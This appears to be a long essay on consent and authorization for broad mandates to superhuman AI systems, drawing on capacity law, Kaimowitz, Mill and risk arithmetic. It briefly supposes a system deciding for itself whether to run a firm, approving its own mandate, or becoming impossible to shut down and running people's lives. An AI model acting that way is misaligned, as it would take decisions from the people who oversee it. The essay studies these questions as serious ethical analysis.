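Someone who believes that nobody can appreciate a broad mandate to a superhuman system may still believe that the business owner's mandate is valid. To hold both views, she has to deny that valid authorization requires appreciation. She can defend that denial by pointing out that everyone fails the criterion. If one patient on a ward cannot connect her diagnosis to her own life, something is probably wrong with the patient, but if nobody can make the equivalent connection for an AI mandate, the criterion may be flawed, or it may be a mistake to apply it to a decision it wasn't designed for.

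Four separate arguments support this view, but some of them justify only an easier test.

### Most adults have to pass

Inclusivity is the principle that an account of capacity must count most ordinary adults as capable most of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, violating this principle is enough to refute an account. Adults are free to make most of their own choices, including ones that harm them, and it would be intolerable if patients had much less freedom than everyone else. Bromwich and Millum (2026) agree in *The Separate Grounds of Competence* that philosophers should immediately reject any account on which most mature adults are unable to consent.

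People can usually satisfy this principle by adjusting the standard. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, den Hartogh (2015) points out that few people would be competent to decide anything if assessors allowed no imperfection in understanding or appreciation. He adds that deciding how much ability is enough is a normative judgment. If so, people may be entitled to set the standard for AI mandates at a level they can meet.

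But inclusivity requires only that most adults be capable of making most choices. An owner who cannot appreciate her five-year mandate can still marry, refuse surgery or sell her house. A theory that denied everyone the capacity for one unusual kind of decision would still count most adults as capable nearly all the time. The argument would be stronger if broad mandates became common. If most people used them to manage their savings, careers and medical care, a criterion that everyone failed would disqualify most adults from making many of the decisions in their own lives.

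### When the stakes set the standard

Everyone could also fail the criterion because of the stakes alone. Buchanan and Brock hold that the required level of ability should rise with the expected harm. Nobody can name a limit to the harm that the research director's successor system might do, so on their view authorizing it might require more ability than any human has.

Bromwich and Millum reply that danger does not make a decision harder. They describe a woman with a mild cognitive impairment and acute appendicitis. The high-stakes decision about surgery is easy for her because she understands that it will probably save her life. But she cannot follow the low-stakes decision about an extra X-ray, which involves weighing a small chance of catching a misdiagnosis against a tiny long-term risk of cancer. A standard that rises with risk could qualify her to decide about the X-ray but not the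 surgery, even though the surgery is the decision she understands.

There are other ways to take the stakes into account. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, distinguishes having capacity from passing a test for it. He argues that riskier decisions require better evidence that the person has the ability, not greater ability. The director would then face a longer, more searching interview, but not an impossible standard. Den Hartogh would openly weigh the harm alongside the person's abilities and values. A regulator who took this approach could stop the director because the possible harm was too great, without pretending that the director was unable to decide.

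### A test with only one result

The purpose argument starts from the function of capacity tests. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, call competence a gatekeeping concept because it sorts people into those who may decide for themselves and those for whom someone else decides. A test that everyone fails can't sort people this way, and it leaves nobody qualified to decide on anyone else's behalf. A patient's decision can pass to a relative or a guardian, but if no human can appreciate the owner's mandate, neither can her guardian or the judge who appoints him.

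The philosopher Mark Wicclair's symmetry argument seems to make this worse. As den Hartogh restates it, a person who is not competent to accept a proposal is not competent to reject it either, because she lacks the authority to choose. The owner could then neither sign nor decline, and no other human could do it for her. The system would be the only candidate with greater ability, so it would decide for itself whether to run her firm.

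That absurd result follows only if the owner's refusal needs the same authority as a patient's. A patient's refusal needs authority because doctors might otherwise treat her against her will. Nobody is trying to impose the system on the owner. If she declines, or if her signature has no effect, she goes on running her firm.

A test that everyone fails can also be informative. If no swimmer who attempts a strait gets across, the lifeguards learn that the strait is hard to swim. Likewise, a test of appreciation can show which mandates people are able to appreciate, even when it doesn't distinguish between people. Peng could appreciate his mandate to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and the owner could appreciate a mandate to invest savings she can spare. If everyone fails when the mandate is to design a successor, the test has shown that this mandate differs from the other two.

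Removing the test from the rules would not settle whether people authorize what they sign. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish two senses of "informed consent". In the first, a person intentionally authorizes a proposal that she substantially understands, without being controlled by others. In the second, her consent satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, Carol, who is 19, decides after careful thought to give her injured twin a kidney, in a state where patients must be 21 to consent to surgery. She has authorized the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute they cite, a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood the disclosure, even if the patient had not. A legislature could similarly make the owner's signature effective without improving her understanding of what she signed.

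Faden and Beauchamp require only substantial, not full, understanding, so they reject the claim that "true" informed consent is never possible. They even allow that a patient could autonomously let her physician make all her treatment decisions, provided she understood that she was giving him this authority and taking on responsibility for doing so. This is a good precedent for a lower standard, although people know far more about what physicians do than about what a superhuman system would do.

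### Ought implies can

Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", a principle usually associated with Immanuel Kant. It means that nobody has an obligation to do what she is unable to do. Applied to capacity, the argument runs:

1. If valid authorization requires appreciation, a principal ought to appreciate a mandate before giving it.
2. Nobody can appreciate these mandates.
3. Nobody ought to do what nobody can do.
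4. So it is false that principals ought to appreciate these mandates, and the requirement lapses.

The mistake is in the first step, which treats a condition for having a power as a duty. If no one can meet such a condition, no one has the power. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the difference between these conditions and duties in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If the law requires witnesses for a will and a man signs his alone, he has broken no duty, but the will is void, even if he could not find any witnesses. Similarly, a baby's inability to appreciate an operation does not make the baby able to consent to it.

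The owner may also have a duty not to give a mandate they cannot appreciate, but they can fulfill it by not signing.

The argument is stronger when the consequences of refusing are just as hard to foresee. The director may have no idea what a competitor will do if he holds back, so a rule against acting without appreciation would forbid every option he has. It seems wrong to blame him merely for choosing without appreciating the consequences. But a person can be blameless without having authority. A passer-by who guesses how to treat an unconscious stranger may do nothing wrong, even though the stranger has not consented.

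### Healthy people who cannot decide

The legal argument is that incapacity requires an impairment, and a healthy developer has none. Under section 2(1) of England's Mental Capacity Act, a person lacks capacity only if she cannot decide because of "an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain".

The UK Supreme Court explained how to apply this in *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), a case about an autistic man who wanted a sexual relationship. A court must first ask whether the person is unable to make the decision, and then whether an impairment causes that inability. The Supreme Court held that JB had to be able to understand that a partner must be able to consent and must in fact consent. It also held that the relevant consequences can include those for other people. The director might therefore have to understand the foreseeable effects of his successor system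 on strangers. But if he failed to, an English court would still not find that he lacked capacity, because no impairment would have caused the failure.

Even when a person has an impairment, a case can depend on whether that impairment causes an inability to decide. In *PC v City of York Council* (2013), the Court of Appeal considered a woman with learning difficulties who wanted to live with her husband, a convicted sex offender. She did not believe he was guilty. The court found too little evidence that her impairment, rather than an ordinary refusal to believe the worst of her husband, had made her unable to decide, so it left the choice to her.

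Ontario's requirement has a weaker basis, because the definition of capacity in its treatment statute does not mention a disorder. Justice Major tied incapacity to a disorder in *Starson*, but he was writing about a man who had one, so a later court could decide that he had not meant to settle what happens when a healthy person lacks the ability.

Even England's clear rule does not guarantee that every healthy adult's agreement is valid. It limits when the state may take a decision away from someone, and it protects people who hold eccentric beliefs or make bad choices. Courts can still set aside a contract if fraud or undue influence led a healthy person to sign it. The owner would have capacity in English law, but her mandate could still be defective for another reason.

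### Laws that test only function

Under Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, a person can lack capacity without having an impairment. She lacks it if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough to choose, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. The Act presumes that she has capacity and, like the English Act, mentions only reasonably foreseeable consequences, so an Irish court would probably not find a healthy owner incapable. But it could not dismiss the question just because she was healthy. It seems unlikely that a person's ability to authorize a superhuman system depends on whether she lives in England or Ireland.

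American statutes vary even more. *The Statutory Codification of Decisional Capacity Standards* (Appel, 2023) collects the definitions of medical capacity in the laws of 41 states and the District of Columbia. Of these 42 definitions, 26 omit the word "appreciate". Kentucky defines capacity as just the ability "to make and communicate a health care decision". Only a few definitions, including those of Virginia, Washington and West Virginia, require a person's incapacity to result from an impairment or disorder.

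These statutes define capacity without naming appreciation, but courts may still need the concept. English judges returned to it after Parliament left the word out. Tennessee's current definition requires a patient to "understand the significant benefits, risks, and alternatives" of treatment. A court could still find that someone like Mary Northern did not understand the benefits of an amputation if she believed her feet were merely dirty.

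### Who sets the threshold

In 1979, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked why adults of normal intelligence may restrict the freedom of people with mild intellectual disabilities. The title of his article, *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded*, uses the standard term of its time. The usual justification was that these people might harm themselves if they married, signed contracts or managed money without supervision. But normal adults also make mistakes that more gifted people would avoid. If a difference in intelligence justifies control, the gifted would be justified in controlling everyone else.

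Normal adults can answer that competence has a threshold. A task requires a certain amount of ability, and everyone who has that amount is equally competent to do it. A mathematician, for example, is no more competent to pay for groceries than a cashier is. Normal adults could then restrict those below the threshold without having to accept restrictions from the gifted, who are more competent than average only if competence is relative.

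Wikler replies that society helps to determine where the threshold falls. If contracts were simpler and mistakes did less harm, more people with disabilities could manage their own affairs. Normal adults meet the threshold largely because society is arranged to suit them. A more gifted majority could arrange a more complicated society to suit itself, and today's normal adults would then fall below the threshold without having lost any ability. Where to set the threshold is therefore partly a question of justice, because a simpler society may disadvantage the more able, while a complicated one deprives the less able of their freedom.

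Wikler returned to the subject in a later book chapter, quoted in *Future Incompetence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He observes that people with mild disabilities may not seem dull on certain farms but do as soon as they move to the city. He then asks whether people with enhanced intelligence would be entitled to take away everyone else's rights, presumably for humanitarian reasons, and answers, "In a word: yes." Gentzel (2023) disagrees in *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*. He accepts that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict incompetent ones for their own good, but argues that this tradition protects "normals" from an enhanced majority.

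On the threshold view, an owner does not become incompetent merely because an AI system is more able than she is, just as a patient does not lose capacity because her surgeon knows more. But if AI systems increasingly write contracts and design financial products for one another, running a firm may come to require more ability than any human has. Like the person who moved from the farm to the city, the owner would then fall below the threshold because her surroundings demanded more of her, and so would everyone else.

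Wikler's gifted majority would be human guardians, but if every human falls below the threshold, the reasoning that lets the more able take charge favors the AI system. The system would run the owner's firm because she was incapable, whether or not she consented. Schrag (1977) points out in *The Child in the Moral Order* that Locke, Kant and later philosophers avoided this kind of conclusion by assuming that no difference between adults comes close to the difference between adults and children. That assumption offers no protection against a system that surpasses every adult in ability by more than adults surpass children. People who want humans to keep their authority therefore have a reason not to base it on being the most able.

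Wikler's argument supports lowering the threshold, since the threshold was never simply a natural fact. But making a task easier is different from declaring that people can do it. Simpler contracts help a person with an intellectual disability manage her affairs, while a court that merely declares her competent leaves her with the same contracts as before. The owner would likewise gain more from a mandate she can understand than from a ruling that she doesn't need to understand it.

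### Consent without appreciation

All four arguments are objections to the criterion, and none provides another basis for authority. Bromwich and Millum offer one, arguing that competence consists of two rights, which writers on capacity have wrongly based on the same abilities. The first is the power to consent, which requires only that a person can value things and treat those values as reasons for acting. The second is a claim against anyone interfering with her decision for her own good. It requires that she can be responsible for the decision, which includes appreciating how the information applies to her.

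Bromwich and Millum give the example of Medhi, a man with moderate dementia who has given blood for many years and takes pride in helping others. A nurse offers him the option of donating plasma instead, but he cannot remember the difference for long enough to compare the two. The four-abilities model would find him incapable of agreeing to give blood, which seems wrong. They argue that he can consent and that nobody has a good reason to stop him. In their view, he could also consent to a risky early trial of a cancer drug, but because he does not understand that the trial's main purpose is not to cure him, someone else should help decide whether he takes part.

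If Bromwich and Millum are right, valid authorization does not require appreciation. The owner values her retirement and knows what powers she is handing over, so her consent is valid even if she cannot foresee the results. Others might still be entitled to stop her for her own good if she could not appreciate her mandate. She may have a defense against this, because Bromwich and Millum accept that people can be responsible if they understand "the implications of their ignorance". But their argument covers only rights a person can waive, so it does not let the director consent for his neighbors.

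Appel also favors accepting a patient's decision if it fits her long-held values, even if she can no longer understand the risks, although he calculates that 32 American jurisdictions would have to change their statutes first. This works best when people know what the decision involves. The owner's wish to retire may fit her long-held values, but nobody can yet compare those values with the sales and dismissals that the system will choose.

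### Void, inapplicable or lower

Dropping the criterion could mean rejecting it in every case, exempting these mandates from it, or keeping only the belief reading of it.

Pugh notes that the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities challenges the gatekeeping role of capacity tests, and that some philosophers would drop the concept of capacity from clinical practice. Universal failure on AI mandates adds little to the case for abandoning the tests, because a test that everyone fails when the decision is about superhuman AI can still identify patients who lack the capacity to make ordinary medical decisions.

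More plausibly, the criterion does not apply to AI mandates. Appel points out that the four-abilities model was meant for patients who once had capacity and lost it through illness. He objects to clinicians extending it to people who simply do not share the values or the science of modern medicine. Applying it to healthy principals would extend it much further. But some principals are not healthy. Suppose the owner believes the system is her late father, who has come back to run the firm he founded. If AI mandates do not require appreciation, her delusion does not count against her signature on that ground.

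| What happens to the criterion | Mary Northern | The owner | An owner who thinks the system is her late father |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void everywhere | Faces no appreciation test | Faces no appreciation test | Faces no appreciation test |
| Inapplicable to AI mandates | Fails | Faces no appreciation test | Faces no appreciation test |
| Kept at the belief reading | Fails | Passes if she accepts the disclosed facts | Fails |

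Keeping the belief reading answers most of the complaints. Most adults could pass, so it is inclusive and does not demand the impossible. It again distinguishes between people, because the deluded owner fails and the healthy one passes. It also fits the impairment requirement, since the failures it detects mostly come from a disorder. The arguments in this debate therefore support lowering the criterion much more strongly than dropping it.

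The lower criterion also resolves the contradiction between the three claims, because healthy principals can meet it. The owner who passes has shown that she is not deluded about her situation, but she can't predict the next five years any better than before. Other bases for legitimacy, such as limits and outside review, could make up for some of what the test no longer requires.

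## The case that no such authorization is valid

Anyone who refuses to weaken the appreciation criterion, and who believes that nobody can appreciate a broad mandate to a superhuman system, must conclude that all such mandates are invalid. On this view, the business owner authorized nothing when she signed the contract, however carefully she read it, and the research director cannot authorize a system to design its successor.

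Under an invalid mandate, the owner's system could still sell her packaging division, just as a surgeon can remove an organ without permission. The validity of her consent determines who is responsible for the result. The loss is largely her own if she gave valid consent, but otherwise whoever sold her the system cannot use her signature as a defense.

A Michigan court came close to this position in 1973, when it held that a man could not consent to an operation, partly because nobody knew enough about it.

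### The Lafayette Clinic experiment

In 1972 Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, doctors at the state-run Lafayette Clinic, proposed a study of "uncontrollable aggression" in 24 men whom Michigan was holding as criminal sexual psychopaths. Some would take a drug that acts on male hormones. The others would have psychosurgery, brain surgery meant to change behavior. Surgeons would put electrodes into a man's brain to look for abnormal activity and destroy any tissue that produced it.

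The doctors found only one suitable patient, whom the court called John Doe. The state had charged him with murdering and raping a student nurse, and a court had committed him in 1955 without a trial. He had spent more than 17 years in a state hospital. According to the Wayne County Circuit Court's *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), Doe signed a consent form that listed paralysis and death among the risks. His parents signed too, although they later said they had agreed only to the electrodes. One committee approved the science and another the consent.

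Shortly before the operation, Gabe Kaimowitz learned of the plan, alerted the *Detroit Free Press* and sued on Doe's behalf. The state withdrew its funding and the doctors gave up the study. The court found Doe's detention unconstitutional and ordered his release, and Doe then withdrew his consent. The three judges still decided whether anyone in his position could consent, because the clinic could have revived the study.

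In Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health (1973), a Michigan court held that an involuntarily detained mental patient cannot validly consent to experimental psychosurgery. Consent has to be competent, knowing and voluntary, and the court found problems with all three.

Two of these problems came from detention. Hospital staff had made nearly every decision for Doe, and he testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he wanted. The staff controlled whether he could have a lamp in his room or go on a picnic with his family. He had agreed to the surgery partly to show them he was cooperative.

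The problem with knowledge was independent of detention. The judges found the facts about this kind of surgery "profoundly uncertain" and concluded that knowledgeable consent to it was "literally impossible". Even Rodin had reported in a memo to Gottlieb that a leading psychosurgeon told him they had no ethical right to operate on patients without epilepsy.

### Ignorance without detention

The finding about knowledge seems to apply to free people as well. In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*, a law review comment from the mid-1970s, Jay Alexander Gold pointed out that if too little was known for Doe to consent, too little was known "for everybody". A healthy professor who volunteered for the operation would have lacked the same knowledge, and so would Rodin. Yet the judges expressly declined to decide whether the operation was lawful.

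In their briefs, counsel for Doe and for a psychiatric association that had joined the case offered a way to resolve this inconsistency. As Gold explains, they argued that neither doubt alone ruled out consent, but both together did. The operation was among the most uncertain experiments the law might allow, and detained patients were among the people least able to consent freely. On this reading, a free person might still have been able to consent to the same operation.

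Gold notes that all experiments involve unknown risks, since otherwise nobody would need to run them. If ignorance alone invalidated consent, medical research on people would have to stop, and Barney Clark's consent to the first permanent artificial heart would have been invalid even if his consent form had been perfect. This reading also avoids both results.

A 1974 commentary, *The Devil's Advocate*, complained that the result depended on whether a court called a patient voluntary and a treatment experimental, a method it called "labelectomy". But the label "experimental" reflected a real difference in what doctors could tell their patients. In *Aden v. Younger* (1976), a California court that found the Michigan ruling persuasive noted that nobody fully understood how either psychosurgery or electroshock therapy worked. But doctors had been giving electroshock for decades, so they could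 describe its usual results even if they couldn't explain them. Similarly, the owner's difficulty is more that no similar firm has yet spent five years under such a system than that her system's reasoning is obscure.

A national commission also did not adopt the strict view. In its report, published as the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977), the commission recommended allowing psychosurgery only for a patient's own health needs and under strict limits, with additional safeguards for prisoners, minors and patients in mental institutions.

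The Michigan judges tied their conclusion to what doctors knew in 1973. They accepted that even detained patients might be able to consent to the surgery once it was an established procedure. This suggests that universal failure could be temporary. But if people may consent only after someone has gathered the knowledge, and gathering it requires people who consent, the knowledge can never be gathered. The judges partly answered this problem by noting that researchers had not yet learned all they could from animals or from less invasive studies of people. A developer could likewise begin with simulated companies, then move to small mandates over money the principal could afford to lose.

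*Kaimowitz* also offers a better way to state the strict position, which is that the owner's consent is not *knowing*. A healthy owner does not lack capacity in English law, but her consent can fail on this ground even if she is competent and has no impairment. This version also avoids a hazard of finding all humans incompetent, which on Daniel Wikler's reasoning might give more intelligent beings a claim to take charge of them.

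### Raising the standard with the stakes

The judges called informed consent "a requirement of variable demands". A doctor needs to be surer of a patient's consent before experimental brain surgery than before removing her appendix. Writers on capacity developed this idea into risk-related standards, under which a person needs more ability to make a more dangerous decision.

*Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) traces the debate to a 1984 article by the ethicist James Drane. Drane argued that the standard for capacity should rise with the harm a bad decision could do, because the greater that harm, the worse it is to leave an incompetent person unprotected. Buchanan and Brock defended a similar standard as the best balance between a patient's self-determination and her well-being.

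Berens and Kim reviewed 41 publications on the question. Of these, 22 supported requiring more ability when the risk is greater, and 12 supported requiring only better evidence of that ability.

Some psychiatrists work this way in practice. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study, describes a woman with anorexia who also had trouble swallowing. One assessor found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she did have the capacity to decide.

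Some simple arithmetic shows how such a standard could disqualify everyone. It is only an illustration and does not come from Drane or from Buchanan and Brock. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a probability *p* that a person's consent is mistaken. Honoring a mistaken consent costs *H*, and overriding a sound one costs *A*. Honoring the consent then has an expected cost of *pH*, and overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*. The assessor should honor it only if

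pH < (1 − p)A, which means p < A / (A + H)

If *A* is 1, the highest acceptable chance of a mistake falls as *H* rises:

| Cost of honoring a mistaken consent (H) | Consent counts only if the chance of a mistake is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 0% |

The owner has kept her house and half her savings out of the system's reach, so the possible harm, *H*, is limited and she could pass the assessment. The director cannot name a limit to the harm his successor system might do. If there is no limit, any doubt about the person authorizing the system is too much, and everyone fails because no assessor can be completely certain about anyone.

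This argument for the strict position does not depend on Yampolskiy's proof or Conitzer's ants. But the last row would be the same for any director, brilliant or careless, so it no longer measures anything about him. Bromwich and Millum's objection also applies, since danger alone does not make a person less able to decide.

Wicclair warned that people who favor paternalism in dangerous cases would set the standard of competence "arbitrarily and unattainably high", as Berens and Kim quote him. He also thought that risk-related standards make respect for competent patients an empty promise, because an assessor who can call a patient incompetent whenever the risk is large enough can keep the promise and still overrule anyone he likes. Brock replied that his account had other criteria for incompetence, so an assessor could not simply point to the danger. That may answer Wicclair in ordinary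 cases, but when the harm is unlimited, the danger alone is enough for a finding of incompetence.

Risk-related standards also conflict with Wicclair's symmetry argument. Under them, a patient might be competent to accept a safe, life-saving drug but not to refuse it, because refusing is much more dangerous. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert rejected this result too in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (1990).

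Den Hartogh sees less of a problem in treating a patient's choice as evidence of her ability. If someone gets a calculation right at the first attempt, we reasonably conclude that he can do it, whereas a wrong answer gives us some reason to doubt it. The same holds for a patient's choice, provided that one option is clearly right. This defense does not help in the director's case, because nobody can clearly identify the right decision, so an assessor can learn little about his ability from whether he says yes or no.

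Culver and Gert would separate whether the director is competent from whether others should let him go ahead. Others could then stop him without calling him incompetent, but their reason would no longer be that he fails to appreciate the mandate.

### Freedom that nobody can sell

A mandate might also be invalid even if the principal understood it perfectly. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery. Mill thought others should usually leave a person's voluntary choices alone, out of respect for his liberty. But someone who sells himself gives up all future use of it, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

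This argument applies even to people who can foresee what they are agreeing to. A man who had lived among slaves and knew exactly what his life would be like still could not bind himself to slavery. The Michigan judges mentioned a similar limit when they said that nobody can consent to his own murder or maiming.

Mill was much more permissive about uncertain risks. In the same chapter, he imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is sure to collapse and there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely dangerous, the officer should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. An owner who has been told that nobody can predict her system has received this kind of warning.

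The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reports a related argument, which draws on Mill, that patients are usually the best judges of their own good and care more about it than their doctors do. The owner may judge poorly what her system will do, but she probably knows better than a stranger whether a comfortable retirement is worth the risk of losing her firm.

Her mandate also lasts only five years, and she can end it sooner. She may be unable to restore her firm to its old form, but the same is true of anyone who sells a business, and such a sale is not usually considered slavery. Mill's argument would have more force against a permanent mandate that covered her money, her work, her medical care and where she lived. It would also apply if the director's successor system became impossible to shut down and began to run people's lives. Most of those people would never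 have agreed to anything, and nothing in Mill's argument justifies selling another person's liberty.

### Never, or not yet

Yampolskiy concludes that developers can never ethically run the experiment of superintelligence. This is much stronger than the ruling in *Kaimowitz*, because he thinks consent to the experiment is impossible by definition, so no discovery could make it possible. But his conclusion depends on his claim that a superintelligence is unpredictable, and his proof shows only that people will fail to predict *some* of its decisions.

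He objects to some superhuman systems but not all. In the interview shanzson describes, he urges developers to build "narrow" superintelligence for particular problems, such as curing breast cancer, and to stop building agents, meaning systems that act on their own. The owner's system has features of both. It is superhuman only in management and finance, but it acts on its own for five years.

More research can end some kinds of ignorance. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project could not quite rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and reported that this seemed very unlikely but that further work was "highly desirable". The project went ahead anyway. Physicists now know that the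 explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere.

On the strict view, no one could validly have authorized that test in July 1945, and everyone's survival does not make the authorization valid in hindsight. But the physicists needed more time, not greater intelligence, to settle the question. The director should wait if his ignorance is like theirs, but waiting will not help him if it is like that of Conitzer's ants.

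The best-known public demand for a halt is also conditional. It is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

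The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon were among those who signed a call to ban AI superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had counted 71,390 signatures.

The Statement is about AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It might therefore cover the director's successor system, but it would not cover the owner's, which is superhuman in only two fields.

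Neither condition requires anyone to appreciate what a mandate authorizes. Scientists could agree that a system was safe and controllable without being able to say what it would do next, and the public could support it because the scientists agreed. Someone who signs the Statement can therefore reject every authorization a laboratory might give today and still accept one given later. That position is much weaker than the claim that no such authorization could ever be valid.

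### Refusing without foresight

Declining a mandate also has consequences that nobody can foresee. If the owner refuses, she cannot predict how five years of competition with firms run by AI will affect her own firm. If a valid decision requires foresight, her refusal seems no more valid than her consent would have been. That requirement would also invalidate many ordinary decisions, since nobody who marries, emigrates or has a child can foresee where it will lead.

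In the arithmetic above, this objection concerns *A*, the loss from overriding a sound consent, which the table fixed at 1. If the owner could lose as much by refusing as by accepting, *A* equals *H*, and the acceptable chance of a mistake is 50 percent however large they are. If both are unlimited, the formula gives no answer.

Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development. Aaronson's own is 2 percent. He accepts this much risk because AI might save humanity from other dangers. In the formula, a limit of 2 percent makes *H* 49 times *A*, so Aaronson in effect treats extinction by AI as 49 times as bad as giving up advanced AI.

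Häggström thinks the present risk is far above any level he would accept. He also warns against applying a risk limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98^35, or just under half.

A defender of the strict position can reply that people know the status quo better and can leave it more easily. The owner has years of accounts and knows her customers and managers. If she declines this year, she can sign next year, when other owners may have tried the system, but if she signs and the system sells a division, she cannot get it back by changing her mind. She needs to appreciate less about refusing because she can reverse it. This justifies treating the two choices differently without claiming that she is competent to make only one of them.

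The reply also partly answers Aaronson's argument. Suppose, for illustration, that the dangers AI could remove have a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone each year. Waiting ten years would then add about one percentage point of risk. If ten more years of safety research would reduce the risk from AI by more than that, it would be better to wait. Aaronson's reason for accepting some risk is therefore a reason to build advanced AI eventually, but not necessarily now.

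But the status quo does not always last. Barney Clark knew well what refusing the artificial heart would mean, and he could not have reconsidered a year later. People dying of diseases that the director's successor system might cure cannot wait ten years either. The owner may have no firm left to hand over if her competitors adopt such systems first. If another laboratory releases its own successor while the director hesitates, he cannot reverse the effects of his refusal.

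Other people can sometimes change the alternatives, however. While still in the clinic, Doe described surgery to a member of the committee that had approved his consent as "a step in obtaining my release". He also said he would want it even if there were other ways to get out, provided testing showed it would help. Once free, he withdrew his consent. His release had taught him nothing new about brain surgery, but he no longer needed the operation to get out. The director's fear of a competitor may influence him in a similar way. If a prohibition bound all the laboratories, he could refuse without losing the race, and he might find that he had never much wanted to take the risk.

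### When no human can decide instead

If no human can appreciate a mandate, the people who usually decide for an incapable person cannot appreciate it either. Only the system itself, or another like it, might understand the mandate well enough. But authorization is meant to keep the decision with someone other than the system, and a system that approved its own mandate would defeat that purpose.

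*Kaimowitz* shows that when a patient cannot consent, the decision does not have to pass to anyone else. The judges held that a parent or guardian could not consent to the surgery if the patient could not. Gold argues in support that too little was known about the operation for either a patient or a guardian to consent knowingly. Gold adds that if guardians could consent when competent patients could not, doctors could use incompetent patients for experiments that were forbidden on everyone else. Nobody could consent, so the operation could not go ahead, and Rodin's greater knowledge of it did not give him the right to decide for Doe.

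This answer is good enough only if people can safely leave things as they are. Suppose an epidemic will kill millions of people before human scientists can develop a vaccine. A superhuman system could probably develop one in time, but only if it controlled laboratories in many countries, and nobody can foresee everything it would do with them. On the strict view, no government could validly authorize that control.

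A government might still be right to use a superhuman system without valid authorization. Doctors sometimes act justifiably without valid consent, and Sprung and colleagues list emergencies among the recognized exceptions to informed consent. A surgeon operates on an unconscious, bleeding accident victim because waiting could kill him and she has no reason to think he would object, not because he has consented. The strict position therefore allows that using a superhuman system may sometimes be right, but whoever uses one must defend the decision itself and cannot rely on anyone's consent.

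An emergency also justifies only what it makes necessary. The surgeon may stop the bleeding, but she may not fix the patient's bad knee, and once he wakes up he makes his own decisions again. Similarly, the system would have to give up the laboratories when the epidemic was over. A comfortable retirement is not an emergency, so this exception would not help the owner. The director might say that a competitor's progress had created an emergency, but he would need evidence that the competitor's system was dangerous and that his own would prevent the harm. The surgeon also has a good idea of what her operation will do. The less anyone can predict what a system will do, the harder it is to show that using it is better than waiting.

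Sprung and colleagues also list waiver, which is more awkward for the strict position. A patient may tell her doctor not to explain the risks and to do what he thinks best. If her consent is still valid, a person can validly authorize something without appreciating what it may do to them. A defender of the strict position could answer that the patient is turning down information her doctor has, whereas the owner cannot turn down a forecast that nobody can make. That difference is real, but it makes the validity of the patient's consent depend on what her doctor knows rather than on what she appreciates.

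## Replacing personal appreciation with limits, review and collective decisions

A patient who tells her doctor to do whatever he thinks best still has some protection. He needs a license, his colleagues can review his work, a court can hold him liable, and she can leave. A mandate to a superhuman system might be legitimate for similar reasons, even if the person who signs it has little idea what it will lead to. On this view, valid authorization requires protections like these instead of appreciation.

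### Donors, customers and legislatures

UK Biobank, a store of blood samples and health records, recruited about 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010. Nobody could have told them which studies would use their samples, and researchers now use methods that did not exist when the donors signed. The donors gave *broad consent*, agreeing to health research in general under a set of rules. The biobank must approve each project, independent advisers oversee the biobank's conduct, and donors may withdraw. The bioethicists Boers, van Delden and Bredenoord summed up the idea in the title of a 2015 article, "Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance".

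A broadly worded consent form is much weaker without such governance. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood to university researchers, mainly hoping for help with diabetes. The form mentioned behavioral and medical disorders in general. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. The tribe sued, and the university settled in 2010 for $700,000.

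Even a well-run biobank is a limited precedent for the business owner, because a donor risks mainly her privacy, while an AI with a mandate could sell the owner's house.

Customers agree to unknown terms whenever they sign a printed contract. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) that a customer specifically agrees only to the general type of deal and the few terms she bargained over. She gives *blanket assent* to the rest, accepting "any not unreasonable or indecent terms the seller may have on his form", provided they do not undermine the bargain.

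Courts set limits on that assent. In 1965 a federal appeals court in Washington considered a furniture store's form contract, which spread each payment over everything a customer had bought there on credit, so that she owed something on every item until she had paid for all of them. When Ora Lee Williams fell behind on a stereo, the store tried to take back things she had bought years earlier. The court held that judges may refuse to enforce unconscionable terms, and told the trial court to decide whether this contract was unconscionable. Williams did not have to foresee what the clause would do to her, because a court could review it afterwards.

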